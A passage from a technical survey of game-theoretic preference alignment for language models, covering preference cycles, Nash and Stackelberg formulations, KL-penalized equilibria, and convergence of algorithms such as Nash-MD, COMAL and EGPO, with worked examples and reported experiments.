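Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for smoothing. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair of chatbots and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to its verdicts. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbot answers, was 96.4%, compared with 95.0% for the standard method with a single baseline. But judging every pair also took many more comparisons. More importantly, the human reference was itself a ranking, which can't contain a cycle, so this test couldn't show whether a method preserves real cycles.

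A better test would collect many votes on all three pairs in each group of three responses. As votes accumulate, the margins in a real cycle should persist, while a cycle caused by random error should fade. Some cycles will always appear by chance, so researchers would need to identify them in one set of votes and check them in another. They could also look at the direction of the cycles, since random errors should produce both directions about equally often. In Tversky's experiment, all the cycles ran in the direction he had predicted.

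Researchers would need to know who cast each vote to tell whether a real cycle comes from a divided population. If the raters fall into groups with different but consistent rankings, the cycle should disappear within each group, and the same groups should predict new votes. A separate score for each group would then capture more than a single pairwise model of everyone. If the three win probabilities around the cycle reliably add up to more than 2, disagreement among consistent raters can't fully explain it. If the judge is a model, researchers could repeat each query with the responses in both orders and collect human votes on the same responses to see whether people's preferences form the same cycles.

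Even a real cycle matters for training only if a model can learn it from the available data. The General Preference Model learned cycles that its developers had built into the labels. A more relevant experiment would train a scalar model and a pairwise model with the same underlying network on the same natural votes, then compare their predictions on new votes. If the pairwise model did better mainly on groups of responses whose cycles persist in repeated votes, that would be good evidence that the scalar model discards real information.

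## The preference game and its Nash equilibrium

When preferences run in a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so a policy can't simply produce the best one. Munos and colleagues turn the problem into a game. Each of two players picks a policy and receives its probability of winning: P(π beats π') for the first player and P(π' beats π) for the second. They look for the policy with the best worst case, which solves

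max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π').

### Why the value is 1/2

The two payoffs always add up to 1 because of antisymmetry, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games are called constant-sum.

Suppose the first player must announce a policy before the second player chooses. The second player can copy it, which gives each a win probability of 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. If the second player announces first, the first player can guarantee at least 1/2 by copying. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the order of announcement doesn't affect the result if the players may randomize. The best guarantee is therefore exactly 1/2, and some policy achieves it against every opponent. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

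Rock-paper-scissors shows why players must be able to randomize. An opponent who knows that a player will choose rock can win every time by choosing paper, but gains no advantage if the player picks each of the three moves with equal probability. A language model randomizes because it samples its responses. However, the theorem assumes that every mixture of responses is available, and a neural network may be unable to produce some of them.

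Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. In their version, each player chooses a lottery over candidates and receives the share of voters who prefer the candidate their lottery draws minus the share who prefer the opponent's. This margin equals 2P − 1, so the equilibrium is the same. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2015, in work on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. They called the equilibrium mixture the von Neumann winner, which exists even when no single option beats all the others.

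### An example with three groups

Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the reward maximizer in a population of three groups. Group 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair, each group splits evenly. The groups make up 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population, where ε is small.

To find the probability that y₂ beats y₁, add the whole of group 1 to half of everyone else:

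(1/3 − ε) + ½ · (2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2.

In the same way, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3 + ε/4. The preferences form a cycle.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three responses in equilibrium. Each response must win exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, since a player could otherwise gain by producing the more successful ones more often. Write a = 1/6 − ε/2 for the amount by which y₂'s chance against y₁ exceeds 1/2, and b = 1/6 + ε/4 for the corresponding amount in the other two pairs. The conditions are then

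- for y₁: b · p₃ − a · p₂ = 0
- for y₂: a · p₁ − b · p₃ = 0
- for y₃: b · p₂ − b · p₁ = 0.

The last condition gives p₁ = p₂, and the first gives p₃ = p₂ · a/b. The probabilities sum to 1 and a + 2b = 1/2, so p₁ = p₂ = 2b = 1/3 + ε/2 and p₃ = 2a = 1/3 − ε.

Suppose a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons in which all three responses appear equally often. The average win probabilities are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃, and the scores follow the same order.

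| ε | Equilibrium probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Response with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.348, 0.348, 0.303 | y₁ |
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | all tied |
| −0.03 | 0.318, 0.318, 0.363 | y₂ |

When group 1's share rises from 30% to 36%, the equilibrium barely changes, but the reward maximizer switches from always producing y₁ to always producing y₂. The reward maximizer is also easy to beat. At ε = 0.03, a policy that always produces y₂ wins about 65% of its comparisons against one that always produces y₁.

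The jump is less abrupt in practice, because developers rarely maximize a score without a KL penalty. At ε = 0.03, the scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by about 0.06. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both equally often, the optimal policy then produces y₁ about 1.8 times as often as y₂, and this ratio changes smoothly with ε.

Munos and colleagues argue that the near-uniform equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. It is, in the sense that every response keeps some probability. But the probabilities only loosely follow the groups' preferences. When group 1 shrinks, its favored response, y₂, becomes more common, and the only response that becomes rarer is y₃, on which group 1 is evenly split. The equilibrium mixes responses so that no single response beats the mixture on average, which is different from giving each group its share.

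### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

With the usual penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π', μ).

Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy μ and receives the other's payment, so the payoffs still add up to 1. The best reply to a given opponent has the same formula as the optimum against a fixed baseline. In equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, so it satisfies

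log π\*(y | x) = log μ(y | x) + P(y beats π\* | x) / τ − log Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* uses the economists' term for this solution, a quantal response equilibrium. Against a fixed baseline, a developer could in principle compute the right-hand side before training. Here π\* appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach it step by step.

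Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium. A short argument shows why there can't be two. Suppose π and π' both satisfy the equation. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply each side by π(y | x) − π'(y | x), and add up over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π, π') + KL(π', π). The right side becomes

[P(π beats π) − P(π beats π') − P(π' beats π) + P(π' beats π')] / τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2) / τ = 0.

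Both KL divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are identical. Without the penalty, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if two responses are exact copies, an equilibrium can divide their total probability between them in any way.

The table applies the equation to the three groups with ε = 0 and a reference policy that strongly favors y₁.

| Penalty weight | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
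|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| τ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| No penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At τ = 0.1, y₂ is more common in the penalized equilibrium than in either the reference policy or the unpenalized equilibrium. This is because the reference policy produces y₁ so often that y₂, which beats y₁, gains the most.

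The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The equilibrium's payoff is still at least 1/2 against any opponent, but that payoff now includes the penalties. Rearranging gives

P(π\* beats π') ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π\*, μ) − KL(π', μ)].

A policy can beat the equilibrium π\* more than half the time only if it is further from μ than π\* is. In the example with τ = 0.1, a policy that always produces y₂ wins about 54% of comparisons against π\*.

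### Majority winners and cycles

A response that beats every other response more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner. If one exists, the unpenalized equilibrium always produces it, because any other policy would lose to it on average. If none exists and no two responses tie, there is still a smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group, which voting theorists call the Smith set. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the equilibrium never produces a response outside the Smith set, and that it mixes several responses when the set contains more than one.

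Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, use a function Ψ of the win probability as the payoff, instead of the win probability itself, and work out which functions preserve each of these properties. For the game to select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, Ψ must be at least Ψ(1/2) at every probability above 1/2 and strictly less than Ψ(1/2) at every probability below 1/2, but it doesn't have to be increasing.

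This result matters because a learned judge distorts the true probabilities, and Ψ can represent that distortion. A badly calibrated judge still leads to the majority winner if it picks the right winner in every pair and gives identical responses a win probability of 1/2. This holds only for the game without a KL penalty, because calibration matters again when the penalty is added.

Shi and colleagues prove that staying inside the Smith set requires a stronger condition: for functions continuous at 1/2, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must always equal 2Ψ(1/2). For a judge, this means that the estimates for the two sides of a pair sum to 1. Log-odds also meet this condition, so a game with log-odds as the payoff stays inside the Smith set too.

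If a judge's estimates are inconsistent, the game can select a response that loses to every other. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle and all three narrowly beat y₄. When rating the first player's response, the judge gives 0.6 to the winner of each pair in the cycle and 0.2 to the loser, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1. It gives y₄ a 0.45 chance against each of the others. If the opponent mixes y₁, y₂ and y₃ equally, each of those three has an average win probability of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.43, while y₄ has 0.45. The first player's solution is then always to produce y₄. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee consistent estimates. Averaging the judge's estimates over both orders of the responses makes them consistent.

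Even with a perfect judge, the equilibrium can also exclude the responses a minority prefers. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, the first is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium produces it every time. The equilibrium mixes responses only when majority preferences form a cycle or tie, so a population can disagree sharply about every pair and still get a single answer. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, learnable payoff function can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting the full range of preferences, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

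A KL penalty can restore the 70% to 30% split, for example if the payoff is the log-odds, the penalty has a weight of 1 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often, but no real language model meets that last condition.

### When the average hides bad losses

The payoff is an average, so it doesn't show whether a policy does fairly well everywhere or usually wins and occasionally fails badly. Suppose the opponent produces four responses equally often. Response A beats each of them with probability 0.6, while response B beats three with probability 0.9 and never beats the fourth. B has the higher average, 0.675 against 0.6, but some developers would prefer A.

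*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes risk-sensitive preference games, which replace this average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, averages only the worst outcomes, for instance the worst quarter. In the example, CVaR gives A a value of 0.6 and B a value of 0. Entropic risk, another such measure, includes every outcome but gives exponentially more weight to low win probabilities.

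Under these measures the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The game is still symmetric because both players value their own outcomes by the same rule, and the paper proves that a single policy playing against itself is still enough to find the equilibrium. The fixed-point equation has the same form, with the risk-adjusted win probability replacing the average. The original minimax guarantee no longer holds, because a policy chosen to avoid bad outcomes may lose more than half its comparisons on average.

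The researchers fine-tuned language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a model judge preferred it to the opponent's and a separate model rated it safer. The opponents were five versions of the starting model with different amounts of sampling randomness, plus three other small models. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst eighth of prompts for policies trained with the same basic method.

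| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

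Entropic risk with a parameter of 10 did better than the ordinary objective on all four kinds of prompt. The other three settings did better on the first two and slightly worse on both kinds of harmful prompt. The paper highlights the 10-point gain on random prompts, but the reported ranges, 27.1 ± 12.3 and 37.1 ± 9.5, overlap. Each evaluation used only 100 samples, so the worst eighth is about a dozen cases. Training on the worst eighth of outcomes didn't give the best results on the worst eighth of prompts. This is less surprising given that the training objective covers bad results against some of the opponent's responses to one prompt, while the table covers bad results on some prompts.

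The claim that robustness does not lower average performance has somewhat better support. In head-to-head comparisons on random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policies did at least as well as the ordinary policy against every opponent, and their safety win rates were 1 to 3 points higher.

If everyone prefers the other response, the win probability is 0 whether the losing response is slightly worse or dangerous. A risk measure applied to win probabilities can't recover that difference, so a developer who cares about severity needs a separate measure of harm, such as the safety model in these evaluations.

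### A leader and a follower

In the Nash game, both players choose without seeing the other's response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has them move in turn. A Leader answers the prompt, then a Follower reads the answer and tries to write one that beats it. The Leader learns to choose answers that are hard to improve on. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

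Without penalties, the Leader has no reason to randomize, because the Follower reacts to the Leader's actual response, not to the probabilities it was drawn from. In the three-group example, the Follower answers y₁ with y₂, y₂ with y₃, and y₃ with y₁. The Leader therefore picks the response with the best chance of winning its worst matchup. If ε is slightly above 0, that response is y₁, which beats y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2.

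Pásztor and colleagues consider this decisiveness an advantage for applications that need consistent output. But it brings back the jump that the Nash equilibrium avoided. When ε falls below 0, the Leader stops choosing y₁ entirely, as the reward maximizer does.

The Follower is the more useful of the two policies. Suppose a user's favorite is one of three responses in a symmetric cycle, and the user can ask for another answer. If the answers are sampled independently from the uniform Nash equilibrium, the chance of seeing the favorite is 56% after two answers and 70% after three. If the Follower instead responds to the latest answer each time, it moves around the cycle, and the chances rise to 67% and 100%.

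In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as both the Leader and the Follower. As the Follower, it received the prompt, the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. They compared this model with models trained by a score-based method and by Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient algorithm of Munos and colleagues.

| Opponent | Leader's win rate (%) | Follower's win rate (%) |
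|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| Score-based training | 61.3 | 65.6 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 50.3 | 59.4 |
| Leader | – | 60.5 |

The Leader only tied with the Nash-trained model, so the gain comes from the second answer. But a second attempt doesn't help by itself. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, its revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals, while the Follower's revisions of the same answers won 60.0%. These figures are all estimates from a preference model trained on the same dataset that guided the models' training, so they reflect success at the training objective more than human approval.

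A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from the open Tülu 3 project, with a separate 70-billion-parameter model as the training judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the Leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower scored only 61.9%. A preferred rewrite can still break a formatting rule that the first answer followed, but most of the Follower's deficit was there before training. The starting model's score dropped to 59.9% when it was given the Follower's prompt, and Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer input caused the drop.

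### Decisions over many steps

So far each player has produced one response. In a long conversation or a robot's task, a policy makes many decisions, and comparing complete histories quickly becomes impractical. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines a game for this setting, the Markov decision contest. The game compares individual moments, each made up of a situation and the action taken in it. A policy's payoff is the average preference for its moments over the opponent's, weighted by how often each occurs in the long run.

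They prove that some policy that considers only the current situation is optimal even among policies that remember the whole history. They also show how to find an exact solution efficiently. With 10 situations and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that fix one action for each situation, and the standard method of solving the game would need a probability for each. Their linear program needs only 41 variables because it works with how often each action is taken in each situation. These proofs assume that a policy's long-run frequencies don't depend on the starting situation.

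Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an iterative algorithm for larger problems, Hedged Policy Iteration, and tested two versions against SPO on 13 simulated robot tasks. On the 11 standard tasks, one version learned significantly faster than SPO on seven and significantly slower on one. SPO gives every step in an episode the same credit, based on how the whole episode compares with others, while the new algorithm evaluates each step. When the researchers gradually spread the credit over more steps, performance fell in most environments.

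The preferences in those 11 tasks came from ordinary reward functions, so they contained no cycles. The other two tasks had cycles. In one, a simulated walker's tall postures beat fast ones, fast ones beat stable ones, and stable ones beat tall ones. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each, which is the rock-paper-scissors mixture spread over time. Both versions of the algorithm learned faster than SPO on these two tasks.

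None of the experiments involved language models, and it is unclear how well the method fits conversation. A preference between moments can't express that a conversation went well as a whole unless each situation includes what came before. For a language model, the situation is usually the full text so far, which never repeats within a conversation. Using long-run frequencies would therefore require a shorter description of the situation or a model of many conversations in sequence.

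## Nash-MD and other algorithms that approach the equilibrium

A few lines of algebra give the equilibrium of a preference game with three responses. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so algorithms approach the equilibrium through repeated updates. Training the policy against itself, the obvious approach, can move it away from the equilibrium when preferences form a cycle.

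### Self-play can go in circles

A simple self-play update makes each response more or less likely according to its win probability against the current policy π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z,

where η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a form of mirror descent, a standard method in optimization. The new policy maximizes η · P(π beats π_t) − KL(π, π_t), so it improves against its opponent without moving far from the current policy.

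Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, test such updates on a cycle in which B beats A with probability 0.9, C beats B with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.8. The equilibrium produces A, B and C with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Their starting policy uses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Against that policy, A wins with probability

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39,

and the same sum gives 0.46 for B and 0.64 for C. With η = 5, the update multiplies the three probabilities by exp(1.95), exp(2.3) and exp(3.2), or about 7, 10 and 25. After rescaling, they are 0.10, 0.36 and 0.54. The table continues the calculation. Its last column gives KL(π\*, π_t), the distance from the equilibrium π\*.

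| Updates | A | B | C | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

C gains first because it beats B, the most common response. Once C is common, A gains, and then B returns. After nine updates B leads again, but the policy is much further from the equilibrium than at the start. The step size is large to keep the table short, and with smaller steps the policy circles more slowly.

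### Averaging past policies

The average of these ten policies is 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31, which is 0.01 away from the equilibrium. The best reply to the ninth policy wins 79% of its comparisons, while the best reply to the average wins 55%.

Averaging works because a response's win probability against a mixture of past policies is the average of its win probabilities against each of them. So if no single response would have won more than 1/2 + ε of its comparisons, averaged over the run, then no response beats the mixture with probability above 1/2 + ε. With suitable step sizes, mirror descent guarantees an ε that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates.

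Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, also relies on averages. At each iteration, a player adopts the best reply to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past policies. The mixture approaches the equilibrium even if the individual replies keep changing.

For a language model, the mixture takes a lot of storage. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 past versions would need about 16 terabytes. A server could avoid running all the versions at once by picking one at random for each answer, but it would still need access to every version. Researchers therefore look for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

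### The Nash-MD update

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, aims for the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. Each update has three steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture m_t of the current policy and the reference policy. Its probabilities are proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty.
2. Find each response's win probability against this mixture.
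3. Reweight the mixture, so that π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m_t)).

For the same cycle, suppose the starting policy is also the reference policy, with η = 5 and τ = 0.1. The mixture then gives the current and reference policies equal weight. The first update is the same as in self-play because the two policies are still identical. The table shows the second update.

| Response | Current policy | Reference policy | Mixture | Win probability against mixture | New policy |
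|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Nash-MD raises C to 0.68 at this point, whereas self-play raised it to 0.78. With further updates the policy spirals inward, and after nine it is at about 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, while the equilibrium with this penalty is 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45. The policy settles away from the equilibrium because it keeps training against a mixture that differs from itself. Removing this error requires shrinking the step size, which also shrinks the reference policy's share of the mixture.

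### The convergence theorem

Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size at update t is η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), then after T updates

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π\* is now the equilibrium with the KL penalty. The main step in the proof is the inequality

KL(π\*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tτ) · KL(π\*, π_t) + η_t · [1/2 − P_τ(π\* beats m_t)] + 2η_t².

P_τ is the payoff including both players' KL penalties. The equilibrium's payoff is at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the bracket is never positive and can be dropped. Each update therefore removes a fraction η_tτ of the distance and adds an error of at most 2η_t². The chosen step sizes balance these two effects.

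Playing against the mixture m_t helps because the update also starts from m_t, so the penalties and the win probability in the bracket refer to the same opponent. They combine into the payoff of the game, for which the equilibrium guarantees 1/2. If the policy played against π_t instead, the win probability would refer to a different policy from the penalties.

Munos and colleagues note that an algorithm by Shani and colleagues also converges, although it starts from the same mixture but plays against the current policy. How fast it converges depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, which is minuscule for a language model. Liu and colleagues later proved a faster rate for this update without that dependence. The rate is linear, also called geometric: with a small enough step size η, each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2.

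A linear rate can still be slow. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires a step size η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5). At the largest step size allowed, reducing the bound on the distance by a factor of ten takes about 230 updates with τ = 0.1 but about 23,000 with τ = 0.01.

### Nash-MD with a neural network

Step 3 of Nash-MD changes the probability of every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. Nash-MD-PG replaces it with a policy gradient. The program samples a response y from the current policy and y' from the opponent π', then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

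∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y beats y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x))].

If the bracket is positive, the update makes y more likely. Suppose y has a 0.7 chance of beating y' and is e⁵ times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy. With τ = 0.008, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.16.

Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. PPO trains a value model to estimate the baseline it subtracts, but here the value 1/2 follows from antisymmetry, so no value model is needed.

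The opponent in Nash-MD-PG is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which is the fixed starting model. The weight on the reference policy is constant. A weight of 0 gives self-play, and a weight of 1 gives training against the reference policy alone. To sample from the mixture, the program runs both models at every token, averages their raw scores with this weight and draws the next token from the result. This only approximates the mixture in the theorem, which combines the probabilities of whole responses.

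Munos and colleagues also propose Nash-EMA, inspired by fictitious play. The policy plays against a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. This avoids storing old policies, but averaging the parameters of neural networks isn't the same as averaging their output probabilities.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on summarizing Reddit posts, using models from 2023. They fine-tuned a T5X-L model on example summaries and used it as both the starting model and the reference policy. A larger T5X model, with 3 billion parameters, supplied the win probabilities during training. For comparison, they also trained a policy with ordinary RLHF, using scores from a scalar reward model of the same size. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps.

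PaLM 2 Large, a Google model not used in the training, judged the results. Each figure below is the share of 2,000 sampled comparisons that the trained policy won, with a sampling error of at most ±0.023.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF policy | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 0.489 | 0.983 |
| Mixture, 0.125 weight on the starting model | 0.598 | 0.982 |
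| Mixture, 0.25 | 0.519 | 0.989 |
| Mixture, 0.375 | 0.561 | 0.987 |
| Mixture, 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.985 |
| Mixture, 0.625 | 0.436 | 0.982 |
| Mixture, 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.965 |
| Starting model only | 0.148 | 0.943 |
| Moving average, decay 0.999 | 0.468 | 0.970 |
| Moving average, decay 0.9995 | 0.320 | 0.961 |

The policy trained with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment. Giving the starting model more than half the weight clearly hurt, and training only against it gave the worst result. The order among the smaller weights is less certain, because the result dips at 0.25 and rises again at 0.375, which suggests that training runs vary by more than the sampling error.

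The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model less often than any other trained policy did, and it also ranked last on this comparison under the judge used in training. Munos and colleagues suggest that this policy may have overfitted to the starting model, but a policy that had done so should at least do well against that opponent. A simpler explanation is that its reward stopped being informative once the policy was winning nearly every comparison.

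The training judge also gave higher scores than PaLM 2 did. In its comparisons, which include the KL penalties, the best mixture scored 0.769 against the RLHF policy and self-play scored 0.741. In PaLM 2's comparisons, self-play did slightly worse than RLHF. Some of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the training judge.

Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment is not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF and was not intended as one. The two approaches used different learned evaluators, and the pairwise model was slightly more accurate on held-out human judgments, at about 0.78 against 0.76 for RLHF's reward model. They also used the same settings for all the Nash methods instead of tuning each one. The comparison between opponents is more informative because those runs shared a judge and a penalty weight.

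### Moving the reference policy

Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, and other policies may beat that equilibrium policy more than half the time. Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL try to reach the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. They solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference policy and repeat. Each solution is closer to the unpenalized equilibrium than the last, so the methods don't need to weaken the penalty.

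In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) call the reference policy a magnet because it attracts the current policy. They prove linear convergence within each round and eventual convergence across rounds, but give no overall rate. Their implementation keeps only one extra model in memory, which serves as both the opponent and the reference policy. The current policy replaces this model after a set number of updates.

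That shortcut weakens the link to the theorem, because the opponent stays fixed for a whole round instead of changing at every update. If a round ran to its optimum, the new policy would be proportional to π_old(y) · exp(P(y beats π_old) / τ). This is the plain self-play update from the start of this section with a step size of 1/τ, so it can also circle the equilibrium.

The experiments ran for three or four rounds, too few to show whether this happens. Wang and colleagues measured the safety of Gemma-2B's responses with a separate cost model, where lower scores mean safer responses. The score on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.18, which is more evidence that a fixed opponent stops being useful. In the largest experiment, four rounds with Llama-3-8B raised the average on six general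 benchmarks only slightly, from 33.16 to 33.95.

COMAL keeps updating the opponent within each round, which is closer to the theory. Its theorem guarantees that the final policy converges to an unpenalized equilibrium, but it gives no convergence rate and assumes that each penalized game is solved exactly. It also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest case, in which a single response beats all others, because the equilibrium then produces only that response.

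Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. Each iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs, so 42 iterations took nearly nine days. For COMAL, they updated the reference policy at the start of the third pass. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, while the methods with a fixed reference policy or none declined earlier.

COMAL's best version beat the best version from every other method. Its narrowest win was 51.3% against INPO, a regression method for the penalized game, when INPO used the same initial settings. With about 800 test prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points, so that margin could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same model as judge in training and evaluation, to test optimization rather than human approval.

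Reaching the unpenalized equilibrium isn't always desirable. Wang and colleagues argue that a penalized equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences, but Munos and colleagues use the penalty partly because a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy. If the reference policy keeps moving, the penalty no longer keeps the trained policy near the responses the preference model was trained on.

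### Looking one step ahead

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses a trial policy as the opponent. The algorithm takes a self-play step from the current policy to get the trial policy, then computes each response's win probability against it. The real update also starts from the current policy, but uses those win probabilities.

In the three-response cycle, the trial step from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.10, 0.36 and 0.54, as before. Against this trial policy, A, B and C have win probabilities of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.61. Updating the starting policy with these win probabilities, with η = 5 and no KL penalty, gives 0.23, 0.22 and 0.55. The distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.12 to 0.08, whereas the plain self-play step doubled it. The trial step shows that C is about to become common, so the real step already raises the probability of A, which beats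 C.

With a KL penalty, mirror descent, Nash-MD and EGPO all fit the same formula:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y beats opponent) + constant.

The opponent is the current policy in mirror descent, the mixture in Nash-MD and the trial policy in EGPO. EGPO's look-ahead step requires a second round of sampling and judging for each update.

EGPO's final policy approaches the penalized equilibrium at a linear rate. It can also come within ε of the unpenalized equilibrium in about 1/ε updates, while the average policy of ordinary mirror descent takes about 1/ε² updates to get as close. Here ε measures how much a player could gain by switching policies. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is roughly 100 updates for EGPO and 10,000 for mirror descent.

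| Algorithm | Equilibrium | Guarantee for the final policy | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | With KL penalty | Distance shrinks like 1/T | Running two models to sample the opponent |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Without penalty | Linear within each round, no overall rate | One extra model in memory |
| COMAL | Without penalty | Linear within each round, no overall rate | Many updates before each change of reference |
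| EGPO | With KL penalty | Linear | Second round of sampling and judging |

Zhou and colleagues report that EGPO beat their baselines after the same number of training epochs, as measured by the preferences they treated as the ground truth.

Nash Mirror Prox, by Tiapkin and colleagues, is another look-ahead method. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) credits them with a geometric convergence rate for the final policy. It also presents its own mirror-descent algorithm, which converges at a rate suited to the structure of the preferences if the step size is set to match that structure. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly without a KL penalty. This method looks ahead by extrapolating from the previous update's win probabilities instead of taking a trial step.

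### What survives in practice

The main convergence theorems assume a table with a separate entry for each response, which an algorithm can adjust without affecting the other entries. Responses can't be adjusted independently in a neural network, so none of the rates above carries over directly to a language model.

The summarization experiment also departed from the Nash-MD theorem in other ways. The theorem assumes a complete optimization and a mixing weight that shrinks toward zero, but the program took one gradient step and kept the weight fixed. Even for a tabular policy, the bound would be weak. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates, it guarantees only that the KL distance is at most 12.5.

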